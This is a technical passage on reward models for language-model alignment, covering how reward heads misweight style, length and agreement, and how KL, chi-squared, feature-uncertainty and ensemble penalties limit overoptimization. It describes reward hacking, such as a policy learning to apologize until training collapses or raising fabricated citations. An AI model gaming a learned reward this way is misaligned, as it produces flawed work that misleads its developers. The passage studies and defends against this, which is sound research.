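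In this design, a model that ignored the prompt would rank the four responses in the same order for every prompt. It would therefore pick the right response for exactly one of the four prompts (25%) and get exactly half of the pairwise comparisons right. Accuracy above these baselines has to come from features that combine prompt and response.

The best of the 24 reward models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, reached 69.97% on pairs and picked the right response out of four about 49% of the time. A model would get about the same four-way result if it followed the stated preference perfectly on about a third of the prompts and ignored it on the rest. Interaction features therefore exist in these networks, but they affect the scores unreliably. Reasoning was the hardest domain for models with a linear head.

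The gap between explicit and implicit models appears here too. The Tulu 3 project built two models on Llama-3.1-8B. The one with a reward head scored 62.7% on pairs, while the one trained with DPO scored 55.4%, not far above what a model that ignores the prompt would score. Some of the apparent errors may be due to wrong labels in the benchmark, since language models wrote both the prompts and the responses, and the authors checked a random 20% of the tasks by hand. But label errors would have to be very common to explain a score of 49%.

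### Quality and the traits that accompany it

When a reward model overrates long answers, the cause may be its features or its head. The features may not distinguish a long good answer from a long bad one, in which case no head can fix the problem. Or the features may distinguish them, but the head gives too much weight to length. We can test this by freezing the features and fitting a new head to comparisons that vary quality and length separately. If the new head ranks the answers well, the problem was in the old head.

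Few studies run exactly this test, but several run similar ones. RM-Bench, a 2024 benchmark, pairs correct answers with wrong ones and varies the style of each. In its easy comparisons the correct answer is longer or more elaborately formatted, in the normal ones the styles match, and in the hard ones the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. Zhou and colleagues report that a plain Bradley-Terry reward model based on Qwen2.5-3B, trained on 10,000 pairs judged by GPT-4o, chose the correct answer in 91.9% of the easy comparisons, 62.3% of the normal ones and 13.6% of the hard ones.

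This model was therefore wrong on six out of seven hard comparisons, which is much worse than chance. Compared with matched styles, making the correct answer elaborate or plain shifted the log-odds by about 2.1 on average, while correctness alone contributed 0.5, so style had about four times as much effect as correctness.

The same network trained on a different set of labelled pairs scored 81.7%, 64.5% and 43.2%, which implies a weight on style about one and a half times that on correctness. Both models started from the same pretrained features, so most of the first model's bias must come from its comparisons, in which elaborate answers presumably tended to win. We cannot say whether the bias is in the head or the fine-tuned features, because training changed both.

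To fix this, they have a strong language model correct a rejected response with as few edits as possible, and pair the original with the correction. The two responses barely differ in length or format, so gradient descent leaves the weight on length near where it started, as we want. The full method raised accuracy on hard comparisons from 13.6% to 32.2%, so style still outweighed correctness in most of them.

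Luo and colleagues provide better evidence about the head because they left the network unchanged. On comparisons about humour, the trained head on Gemma-2B-RM's features got 69.0% right, while using the tenth principal direction as the head got 96.4%. For user-friendliness, the figures were 50.6% and 79.8%. Picking the best of 100 heads on the same test items inflates these accuracies, but with 80-odd items and a free choice of sign, the best of 100 useless heads would reach only about 65%. Using five labelled comparisons to weight the heads gave 97.5% for humour and 78.9% for user-friendliness. The features therefore already contained these distinctions, but the single head trained on everyone's preferences had failed to use them.

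Lochab and Zhang (2025), in *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment*, also improve a reward model without retraining it. They add a small component that models a distribution over rewards, and report gains of up to 5.97% on safety-related tasks and delayed reward hacking, in which the policy exploits errors in the reward. The errors they corrected could therefore be fixed without changing the network. *HARVE* (2026) directly edits the head's weight vector to make it resist hacking, while its fine-tuning baselines freeze the head and adapt the network. Editing the head can succeed only where the features already separate the exploit from real quality.

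*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) concludes that text embeddings alone do not capture human preferences well. It adds hand-made features to the representation learned by DeBERTa, an older and smaller language model, and reaches 83% pairwise accuracy. It also finds a slight preference for longer and more positive responses, too weak to explain the model's decisions by itself.

In a controlled test by Razin and colleagues, explicit reward models learned to prefer agreement with the user from eight handwritten responses and applied that preference to every paraphrase. Although they did not intend the test to show this, agreement is evidently easy to read from the features of even a small model. If raters favor agreement slightly too much, a linear head will extend that bias to wordings nobody has compared. However, the test didn't vary agreement and truth independently, so it cannot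 show whether the same features separate agreeing with a true statement from agreeing with a false one.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a similar failure in one training run, where the reward model had learned to score apologies highly and the policy kept apologizing until training collapsed. The paper proposes feeding the policy's hidden states to the reward model to keep it up to date. It also shows that the hidden states for the same prompt and response change considerably during policy training. Features taken from the policy are therefore not a fixed $\phi$, and coverage computed at the start of training may not hold later.

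### Far from the training data

In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020), Keyulu Xu and colleagues studied how networks built from ReLU units behave on inputs unlike any they were trained on. Each unit computes $\max(0,a\cdot x+b)$. As the input moves outward along a ray, $x=tv$, each unit eventually stays on or stays off, so the network's output becomes a linear function of $t$. Xu and colleagues proved that very wide two-layer networks approach this linear behaviour quickly.

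They showed that such a network recovers a linear target exactly if the training inputs include a set of perpendicular directions spanning the space, together with their opposites. This condition is close to feature coverage, although the network itself is nonlinear. If the data miss a direction, the network still extrapolates in a straight line, but the slope can be wrong.

Reward models differ from this setting in two ways. Text does not move along a ray, and Llama and similar models rescale the final hidden vector to a roughly fixed length before passing it to the head. A policy can therefore change the feature vector's direction but hardly its length, which limits the score, though the limit is high. If feature vectors pointed in random directions in 4,096 dimensions, a vector aligned with $\theta$ would score 64 standard deviations above the mean.

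More reassuringly, Katie Kang and colleagues found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend to Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) that predictions drifted towards a constant as the inputs became less familiar. They saw this on eight data sets, mostly of images, and the constant was often close to the best prediction one could make without looking at the input. They attribute the drift to unfamiliar inputs producing smaller internal features, so that the fixed bias terms dominate the output.

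A reward model that did this would give every strange response about the same middling score. Best-of-$n$ sampling selects scores well above average, so strange responses would seldom win, which amounts to mild built-in pessimism. But rescaling the last hidden vector removes the most direct way this could happen, and the drift is an average over inputs that nobody selected for their scores.

Optimizing against a reward model selects for responses that it scores wrongly. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian et al., 2025) used reinforcement learning to train a policy to find low-quality responses that are unlike the training data but still receive high rewards. The policy found them reliably, even for Nemotron 340B, a reward model about forty times the size of most of those discussed here. Adding these responses to the training data made the reward models more robust and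 delayed reward hacking, so the failures could be reduced once they were found.

### Held-out accuracy and optimization

On an optimistic reading of this evidence, pretrained networks already represent most of what raters care about, so a modest number of well-chosen comparisons is enough to find it. The results on humour and on paraphrased agreement support this quite strongly. One objection is that in each case the experimenter knew which trait to look for and supplied labels that isolated it. Ordinary comparisons have no such labels, and reward models trained on them weight style above correctness and lose a third of their advantage when someone rewords the answers. I find this objection more relevant to offline training, where the developer has to know about a trait before collecting the data that would separate it from quality.

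Nearly all of these measurements are also accuracies on pairs that somebody else chose. Suppose one response in 1,000 has a flaw that makes the reward model score it above everything else. Such a response appears in about 0.2% of random pairs, so even if the model gets all of those pairs wrong, its accuracy drops by only 0.2 points. But best-of-1,000 sampling would select a flawed response 63% of the time.

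Existing benchmarks show milder versions of this. In *RMGAP*, two ways of using Qwen2.5-7B as a judge score 61.3% and 58.2% on pairs, but both pick the best of four about 37% of the time. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* found that higher preference accuracy need not lead to better best-of-$n$ selection. Retraining the linear head on verified outputs of the policy itself made it better at choosing captions but worse on the benchmark.

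## Penalizing unfamiliar features or improbable responses

Optimization can make a rare flaw common, so developers subtract a penalty from the learned reward where they have little reason to trust that reward. The usual penalty applies when a policy makes a response much more probable than the reference policy did. A less common penalty applies when a response's features change in directions where the compared pairs rarely differed.

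### What a KL penalty guarantees

Policy training with a KL penalty maximizes

$$\mathbb E_x\Big[\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\,\hat r(x,y)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)\Big],\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\Big]$$

Estimating the KL divergence requires sampling from the new policy during training. Song and colleagues call this procedure online RLHF, even though it collects no new labels.

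Suppose the learned reward always lies between $-R'$ and $R'$, which a developer can ensure by clipping it. The reference policy has a divergence of zero from itself, and the trained policy must score at least as well on the objective. The penalty it pays therefore cannot exceed the reward it gains, which is at most $2R'$, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})\le\frac{2R'}{\beta}$$

With $R'=5$ and $\beta=0.1$, the divergence is at most 100.

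Song and colleagues use this limit to weaken the coverage requirement. Let $C_K$ be the largest density ratio of any policy whose divergence is at most $K=2R'/\beta$. They prove that the policy learned by online RLHF scores at most a constant times $C_K\sqrt\varepsilon$ below the best policy on the penalized objective, where $\varepsilon$ is the mean squared error of the reward under the reference policy. Their guarantee for DPO has the same form but requires a bound on the density ratio of every possible policy.

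For text, this difference is small. With $10^{470}$ possible responses, at least one has a reference probability of $10^{-470}$ or less. A policy with a divergence of 100 can give that response a probability of 9%, so $C_K$ is only about eleven times smaller than the bound over all policies. The exact maximizer of the objective has a lower ratio, but its upper bound, $e^{2R'/\beta}$, is still about $10^{43}$ here.

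### When the reference policy misses responses

DPO's loss depends only on the compared responses and has no separate penalty on the policy's own samples. Song and colleagues prove that DPO can therefore fail badly when the reference policy never produces some response.

Their construction has three responses, A, B and C, and the reference policy gives C zero probability. Suppose DPO's implicit reward, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ up to a constant, is within 0.01 of the true reward on A and B. With $\beta=0.1$, a policy can satisfy this while giving A and B only $e^{-0.1}$, or 90.5%, of their ideal probabilities. The other 9.5% goes to C, so the divergence from the reference policy is infinite and the penalized objective is $-\infty$.

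The infinite loss comes entirely from the KL term. If true rewards lie between −5 and 5, moving 9.5% of the probability to C lowers the average reward by at most 0.95. A real language model also assigns some probability to almost every string, so the divergence would be large but finite. The construction is still a good reason not to rely on DPO's implicit penalty.

Online RLHF can fail in the same way if the learned reward of C is unbounded. Song and colleagues acknowledge this and rule it out by assuming a bounded reward. That assumption is natural for a reward model with clipped scores, but DPO's implicit reward is unbounded.

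They also propose a hybrid, HyPO, which applies the DPO loss to the old comparisons and a KL penalty to fresh, unlabelled samples from the policy. On a summarization task, HyPO raised the win rate judged by GPT-4 from 42.2% to 46.4% for a 1.4-billion-parameter model, and from 44.4% to 50.5% for a 2.8-billion-parameter model. The divergence fell from 44.9 to 27.1 for the smaller model and from 69.0 to 49.0 for the larger. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct on general chat, HyPO had a length-adjusted win rate of 30.7%, compared with 28.4% for DPO and 26.0% for the starting model. HyPO and DPO used the same labels, so extra preference data cannot explain the improvement.

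### Why a small divergence allows enormous density ratios

A divergence of 27 sounds modest, but it is an average of logarithms. The average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average, so

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\Big]\ge e^{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

For the smaller HyPO model, the average density ratio is therefore above 500 billion, although its summaries had at most 53 tokens.

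Ratios of this size are common. In *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024) cite an average density ratio above $e^{25}$, or 72 billion, during RLHF training, from a plot in an earlier paper by Bai and colleagues. Ye, Xiong and colleagues also considered using Gemma-7B-it to generate the responses for training the smaller Gemma-2B-it. The average divergence between the two models over 15,000 prompts was 456.4, so by the inequality above, the average ratio is at least $10^{198}$. They conclude that coverage coefficients based on such ratios probably become extremely large in practice.

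A large average can come from a few extreme responses, so we may also want to know what share of a policy's responses have a large ratio. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, prove a bound on this share while studying how pretraining prepares a model for later training. For any two distributions and any $N>e$,

$$P_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\ge N\Big]\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})}{\log N-1}$$

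With a divergence of 25, this bound allows half of the policy's responses to have ratios above $10^{22}$. The bound is provably tight for some pairs of distributions, so a better proof would not remove the problem.

A policy can exploit this. Suppose one reference response in $10^{10}$ has a flaw that the reward model overrates by 10, and all other rewards are exact. The root-mean-square error under the reference policy is then 0.0001. A policy that writes only flawed responses has a divergence of $\log 10^{10}$, or 23, from the reference policy. With $\beta=0.1$, the penalty is 2.3 and the gain in learned reward is 10, so training will favor this policy.

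### The chi-squared penalty

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, penalize the average density ratio itself instead of the average of its logarithm:

$$\mathbb E_{\pi}[\hat r(x,y)]-\beta\,C^\pi,\qquad C^\pi=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\Big]$$

$C^\pi$ is related to the chi-squared divergence by $D_{\chi^2}=\tfrac12(C^\pi-1)$. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average reward error under the new policy $\pi$ is at most $\sqrt{C^\pi}$ times the root-mean-square error under the reference policy. In the example, the policy that writes only flawed responses has $C^\pi=10^{10}$, so with $\beta=0.1$ the penalty is a billion.

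Their practical algorithm, χPO, combines the chi-squared and KL penalties. The best policy then satisfies

$$\hat r(x,y)=\beta\Big(\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}+\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\Big)+Z(x)$$

where $Z(x)$ is a constant for each prompt. Substituting this expression for the reward in the Bradley-Terry loss gives χPO, which differs from DPO only in the added density ratio and in clipping the difference between the two responses' implicit rewards.

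The logarithm dominates when the ratio is small, and the ratio itself dominates when it is large. If learned rewards differ by at most $R$, the ratio for any response is at most $1+R/\beta$, compared with $e^{R/\beta}$ under a KL penalty alone. With $R=10$ and $\beta=0.1$, the limits are 101 and about $10^{43}$. The share of flawed responses in the example can therefore grow to at most about one in $10^8$.

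Huang and colleagues prove that, with a suitable $\beta$, χPO falls short of any comparison policy $\pi^*$ by at most a constant times

$$R\,e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^*}\log(N/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $N$ is the number of rewards in the class, which has to contain the true reward. As with other pessimistic methods, only the comparison policy needs good coverage. The suitable $\beta$ depends on $C^{\pi^*}$, and they know of no way to choose it from the data. A choice that does not require knowing $C^{\pi^*}$ replaces $\sqrt{C^{\pi^*}}$ with $C^{\pi^*}$. The factor $e^{2R}$ is about 500 million for $R=10$, so the theorem is more informative about how the loss depends on coverage than about how many comparisons one needs.

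This safety also limits how far the policy can move from the reference policy. A ratio limit of 101 lets it concentrate on the best 1% of the reference policy's responses, much like best-of-101 sampling. It cannot adopt a response that the reference policy almost never writes, even if the comparisons clearly show that the response is better. Huang and colleagues note that the feature coverage used by Zhu and colleagues improves on density ratios but is specialized to linear function approximation, and that their own techniques do not appear able to give guarantees that use the structure of the reward class in this way.

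### Penalizing uncertain features

The chi-squared penalty has a close counterpart for linear rewards. When raters compare two independent responses from the reference policy, $D_{\chi^2}$ is exactly the square of the coverage coefficient for the class of all reward functions. If we assume the reward is linear, the coefficient becomes a norm of features, and we can penalize that instead:

$$\tilde r(x,y)=\hat\theta\cdot\phi(x,y)-\alpha\,\big\|\phi(x,y)-v(x)\big\|_{(\Sigma_D+\lambda I)^{-1}}$$

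Here $v(x)$ is the average feature vector of the reference policy's responses to the prompt. Pessimistic maximum likelihood applies the norm to the policy's average features, whereas this version penalizes each response separately. This makes it more cautious, because errors on different responses can't cancel. But it works with any training algorithm that needs one score per response.

To compute the penalty for a neural reward model with a linear head, a developer can:

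1. Run the model on both responses in every comparison, record the last-layer features, and subtract one vector from the other.
2. Average the outer products of these differences to get $\Sigma_D$, add $\lambda I$, and invert the result.
3. Sample several responses from the reference policy for each training prompt and average their features to get $v(x)$.
4. For each new response $y$, set $u=\phi(x,y)-v(x)$ and subtract $\alpha\sqrt{u^\top(\Sigma_D+\lambda I)^{-1}u}$ from its score.

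With 4,096 features, the inverse has 16.8 million entries, so step 4 takes about 17 million multiplications per response. An 8-billion-parameter reward model performs several hundred times as many multiplications for each token it processes.

*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) bases its penalty on last-layer features for the same reason. It argues that the head's weights come entirely from the preference data, so the reward is uncertain for a response whose features resemble none of those data. The paper uses the features to measure how similar a response is to those in the preference data, and penalizes low similarity during policy training.

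### The Bayesian reading

The feature norm is also a standard deviation. Suppose that before seeing any labels we think each weight is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation $\tau$. If compared responses are close in reward, each comparison contributes a curvature of about ¼, and the weights are approximately normal after $n$ comparisons, with covariance

$$\Big(\frac n4\,\Sigma_D+\frac{1}{\tau^2}I\Big)^{-1}$$

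The standard deviation of the reward gap for a feature difference $u$ is therefore

$$\frac{2}{\sqrt n}\,\|u\|_{(\Sigma_D+\lambda I)^{-1}},\qquad \lambda=\frac{4}{n\tau^2}$$

Setting $\alpha=4/\sqrt n$ subtracts two standard deviations. If the comparisons never varied in the direction of $u$, the standard deviation stays at $\tau$ times the length of $u$ however many labels there are, so the penalty depends on how large we assumed the weights could be.

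A penalty of two standard deviations is enough for a response chosen in advance. For a response that training found by searching for high scores, the error can be about $\sqrt d$ standard deviations with $d$ features, or 64 with 4,096 features. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva, 2026) uses a confidence width that would be about 217 standard deviations with 4,096 features, 100,000 numerical labels, and noise and regularization of 1. A penalty that large would rule out most improvements, so in practice developers have to tune $\alpha$.

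The Bayesian argument also doesn't by itself justify subtracting the uncertainty. If the assumed distribution of weights were right, we would get the highest expected reward by using the average weights with no penalty. Those averages are zero in uncovered directions, so a change there would count as neither good nor bad. The penalty makes sense if we think the unfamiliar changes found by optimization are more often harmful than helpful, or if we care about the worst case more than the average.

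A Bayesian treatment can also include the rest of the network. Laplace-LoRA fine-tunes a model with LoRA, then approximates the uncertainty in the LoRA parameters with a normal distribution. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026) gives the variance of an output as $J(F+\lambda I)^{-1}J^\top$, where $J$ contains the output's gradients with respect to the parameters and $F$ measures the curvature of the loss. If training changes only a linear head, $J$ is the feature vector and the formula reduces to the feature norm.

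*Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) applies Laplace-LoRA to a trained reward model and uses the resulting variance as a penalty. It computes the variance separately for each prompt-response pair, so the penalty includes uncertainty shared by all responses to the prompt. This shared uncertainty can hide differences in uncertainty between responses. If the shared part has a standard deviation of 3, and two responses have independent deviations of 0.5 and 1.5, their total deviations are 3.04 and 3.35. Their penalties then differ by 0.31 standard-deviation units instead of 1. Computing the variance of the difference in reward between each response and a reference response removes the shared part.

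### Ensembles

A developer can train an ensemble of reward models on the same comparisons, or on different samples of them, and use the models' disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. The developer can then score a response by the lowest score from any model, or by the average score minus a multiple of the spread.

If the ensemble members differ only in their linear heads, the heads' starting weights matter a great deal, because gradient descent leaves those weights unchanged in uncovered directions. Heads that all start at zero agree perfectly in those directions, where they should disagree most. Heads that start with different random weights keep those differences, so they disagree there.

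Coste, Anwar, Kirk and Krueger tested ensembles in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), using a larger gold reward model in place of human raters, as Gao and colleagues had done. Choosing responses by the ensemble's cautious score practically eliminated overoptimization in best-of-$n$ sampling and improved performance by up to 70%. In reinforcement learning, the cautious score reduced overoptimization, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it without lowering performance. This is good evidence for using both kinds of penalty, though the gold model was itself a neural network and may share errors with the ensemble that human raters would not make.

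Shared errors are the main limit on ensembles. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) found that ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because all the members sometimes made the same mistake. Ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning. We would expect this if members with the same pretraining have similar features and so omit the same properties of a response.

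A reward model can also be uncertain because raters disagree, which is different from having too little data. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes how Lou and colleagues model rater noise with a probabilistic head and lack of data with an ensemble. The combination improved RewardBench scores and the policies trained with it. A policy should not avoid a response only because raters are evenly split on it, so a coverage penalty should use only the part of the uncertainty that more data would reduce.

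### Rare wordings and uncovered traits

Penalizing improbable responses and penalizing unfamiliar features sometimes give opposite results. Suppose the reference policy answers a factual question correctly in 10% of its replies, and raters have compared many independent pairs of these replies. On a medical question, the policy adds a safety warning to 20% of its replies, but the developer discarded every pair in which only one reply had a warning. The features record whether a reply is correct and whether it has a warning. The table shows three possible changes to the policy, with coefficients computed from the comparisons on the same question.

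| Change | KL divergence | Average density ratio | Feature coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always correct, in the usual mix of wordings | 2.3 | 10 | 2.1 |
| Always correct, in one wording of probability $10^{-20}$ | 46 | $10^{20}$ | 2.1 |
| Always adds a warning | 1.6 | 5 | infinite |

With $\beta=0.1$, the KL penalties are 0.23, 4.6 and 0.16. The penalty for the rare wording is twenty times that for the usual mix, although their answers are equally correct. A KL penalty therefore discourages a policy from settling on an unusual phrasing even when its content is well covered. The feature penalty is the same for both, which is right only if raters don't care about the wording. Real reward models don't give paraphrases identical features, so a rare wording would carry some feature penalty too.

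The KL penalty for adding a warning is small because the reference policy often adds one. But the comparisons don't show whether raters want a warning, and only the feature penalty accounts for this. If the developer had kept all the independent pairs, only one response would have had a warning in 32% of them, and the coefficient would have been 1.4. A KL penalty can substitute for coverage only when the reference policy also wrote the compared responses. For example, if Gemma-7B-it writes those responses and Gemma-2B-it is the reference policy, staying close to Gemma-2B-it does not keep the policy close to the data.

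### Choosing which comparisons to collect

Instead of avoiding uncertain directions, a developer can buy labels that make them less uncertain. Active reward modelling uses the feature norm to decide which pairs to send to raters. One common rule, D-optimal design, chooses the pairs that most increase the determinant of the information matrix $H=\sum_i h_i z_iz_i^\top+\lambda I$, where $h_i$ is the slope of the logistic function at the predicted reward gap. Adding one pair with feature difference $z$ and slope $h$ multiplies the determinant by

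$$1+h\,z^\top H^{-1}z$$

so the best next pair has an uncertain gap and responses that are close enough in reward for the label to be informative. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) compares this rule with others, including one that picks the pair with the largest norm $\|z\|_{H^{-1}}$ and ignores the slope for the new pair. The paper freezes the language model and trains only the linear head, because its bounds on the number of labels would not hold if the features kept changing.

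*Reviving The Classics* (2025) applies D-optimal design to the last-layer features of a small neural network that takes language-model embeddings as input. The method performed well and stably in experiments that varied the number of candidate pairs and the width of the network. The paper suggests this is because the embeddings are already close to linear features, and warns that the method depends on the features being informative. Because the network's earlier layers also learn from the labels, the paper compares its procedure to empirical Bayes, which estimates the prior from the same data as the posterior.

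Zhang and colleagues study how to avoid wasting labels on directions that no good policy uses, in a setting with numerical rewards. A learner has a fixed pool of recorded actions without rewards and can pay for labels on a few of them. It fits a linear reward to the labels, subtracts a feature-norm penalty, and trains a policy on the whole pool. They prove that the policy's loss is at most the sum of a term that depends only on the pool and a term proportional to

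$$\sqrt{\mathbb E_{\pi^*}\big[\phi^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi\big]}$$

where $\Lambda$ is $\lambda I$ plus the sum of $\phi\phi^\top$ over the labelled actions. Labels are therefore useful to the extent that they reduce uncertainty where the best policy $\pi^*$ goes.

Nobody knows the best policy in advance, so the method, SURE, uses the current one. It prioritizes labelling uncertain states from which the current policy can reach states that it values highly. The table shows the share of states each method had to label to reach 95% of the performance obtained with every reward labelled, averaged over 50 trials.

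| Task | SURE | Uncertainty only | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 0.20% | 1.96% | 2.25% |
| Large maze | 0.15% | 2.79% | 2.88% |
| Simulated running robot | 0.71% | 2.49% | 7.06% |

In the mazes, choosing labels by uncertainty alone was hardly better than choosing them at random. It helped much more with the robot, where Zhang and colleagues think uncertainty about the reward was the main obstacle. Because all the methods used the same pessimistic reward, these results compare ways of choosing labels and don't test whether the penalty works. Mazes and robots with numerical rewards are also very different from comparisons of text. But the results support the earlier objection to designs that lower uncertainty in every direction.

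A developer cannot make up for a direction missing from the pool by choosing which items to label. If every feature vector in the pool is perpendicular to $u$, then $u^\top\Lambda^{-1}u=\|u\|^2/\lambda$ whichever items the developer labels. Zhang and colleagues give the exact condition, which is that the pool's features must span every direction the best policy uses. For comparisons, the pool must contain pairs that differ in those directions. A developer with a language model can often write or sample such pairs, but must know which directions are missing.

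### Using both penalties

Feature penalties, Bayesian heads and active selection all depend on what the features represent. In the earlier example, $\phi$ records specificity but not fabricated citations. With $\beta=0.2$, the KL penalty alone lets the share of replies with fabricated citations rise from 0.01% to 69%. Subtracting two standard errors from the learned gain reduces this only to 35%, because the learner is confident about specificity. The combined chi-squared and KL penalty with the same $\beta$ holds the share to 0.09% without needing a feature for fabricated citations.

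The objection to relying on probabilities alone is that the same penalty would hold a useful trait to 0.09% too. If the features are good, a developer could use a weaker penalty on probabilities and let the feature penalty distinguish well-covered improvements from poorly covered ones. A combined score for each response is

$$\hat\theta\cdot\phi(x,y)-\alpha\,\|\phi(x,y)-v(x)\|_{(\Sigma_D+\lambda I)^{-1}}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

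A developer who trusts the features less can replace the KL term with the mixed chi-squared one. The right balance depends on how likely the features are to omit something important, which neither penalty measures. We think this is a strong case for using both, since they fail in different ways and a moderate amount of each does less harm than a very strong version of one.

The reference policy can also change during training. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a KL penalty toward a fixed model can fail even when the reward is known exactly. In the paper's example, the starting model writes the best response at least one time in six. A basic policy-gradient method then makes that response exponentially unlikely while the average reward rises, and takes exponentially long to recover. The paper's fix is to reset the reference repeatedly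 to the latest policy. With a learned reward, however, each reset can move the reference further from the compared responses. The feature penalty does not weaken in this way if the developer keeps $\Sigma_D$ and $v(x)$ fixed, but resetting is safer if the developer also collects fresh comparisons from the new policy.

Even together, the penalties do little to prevent a flaw that is common in the reference policy's replies but not captured by the features. Suppose 20% of those replies are overconfident, and overconfidence tends to accompany specificity, which the reward favours. Making every reply overconfident requires a divergence of only 1.6 nats from the reference policy, and the features show only a familiar increase in specificity. To detect the flaw, a developer has to show raters new pairs that differ in overconfidence but not in specificity.
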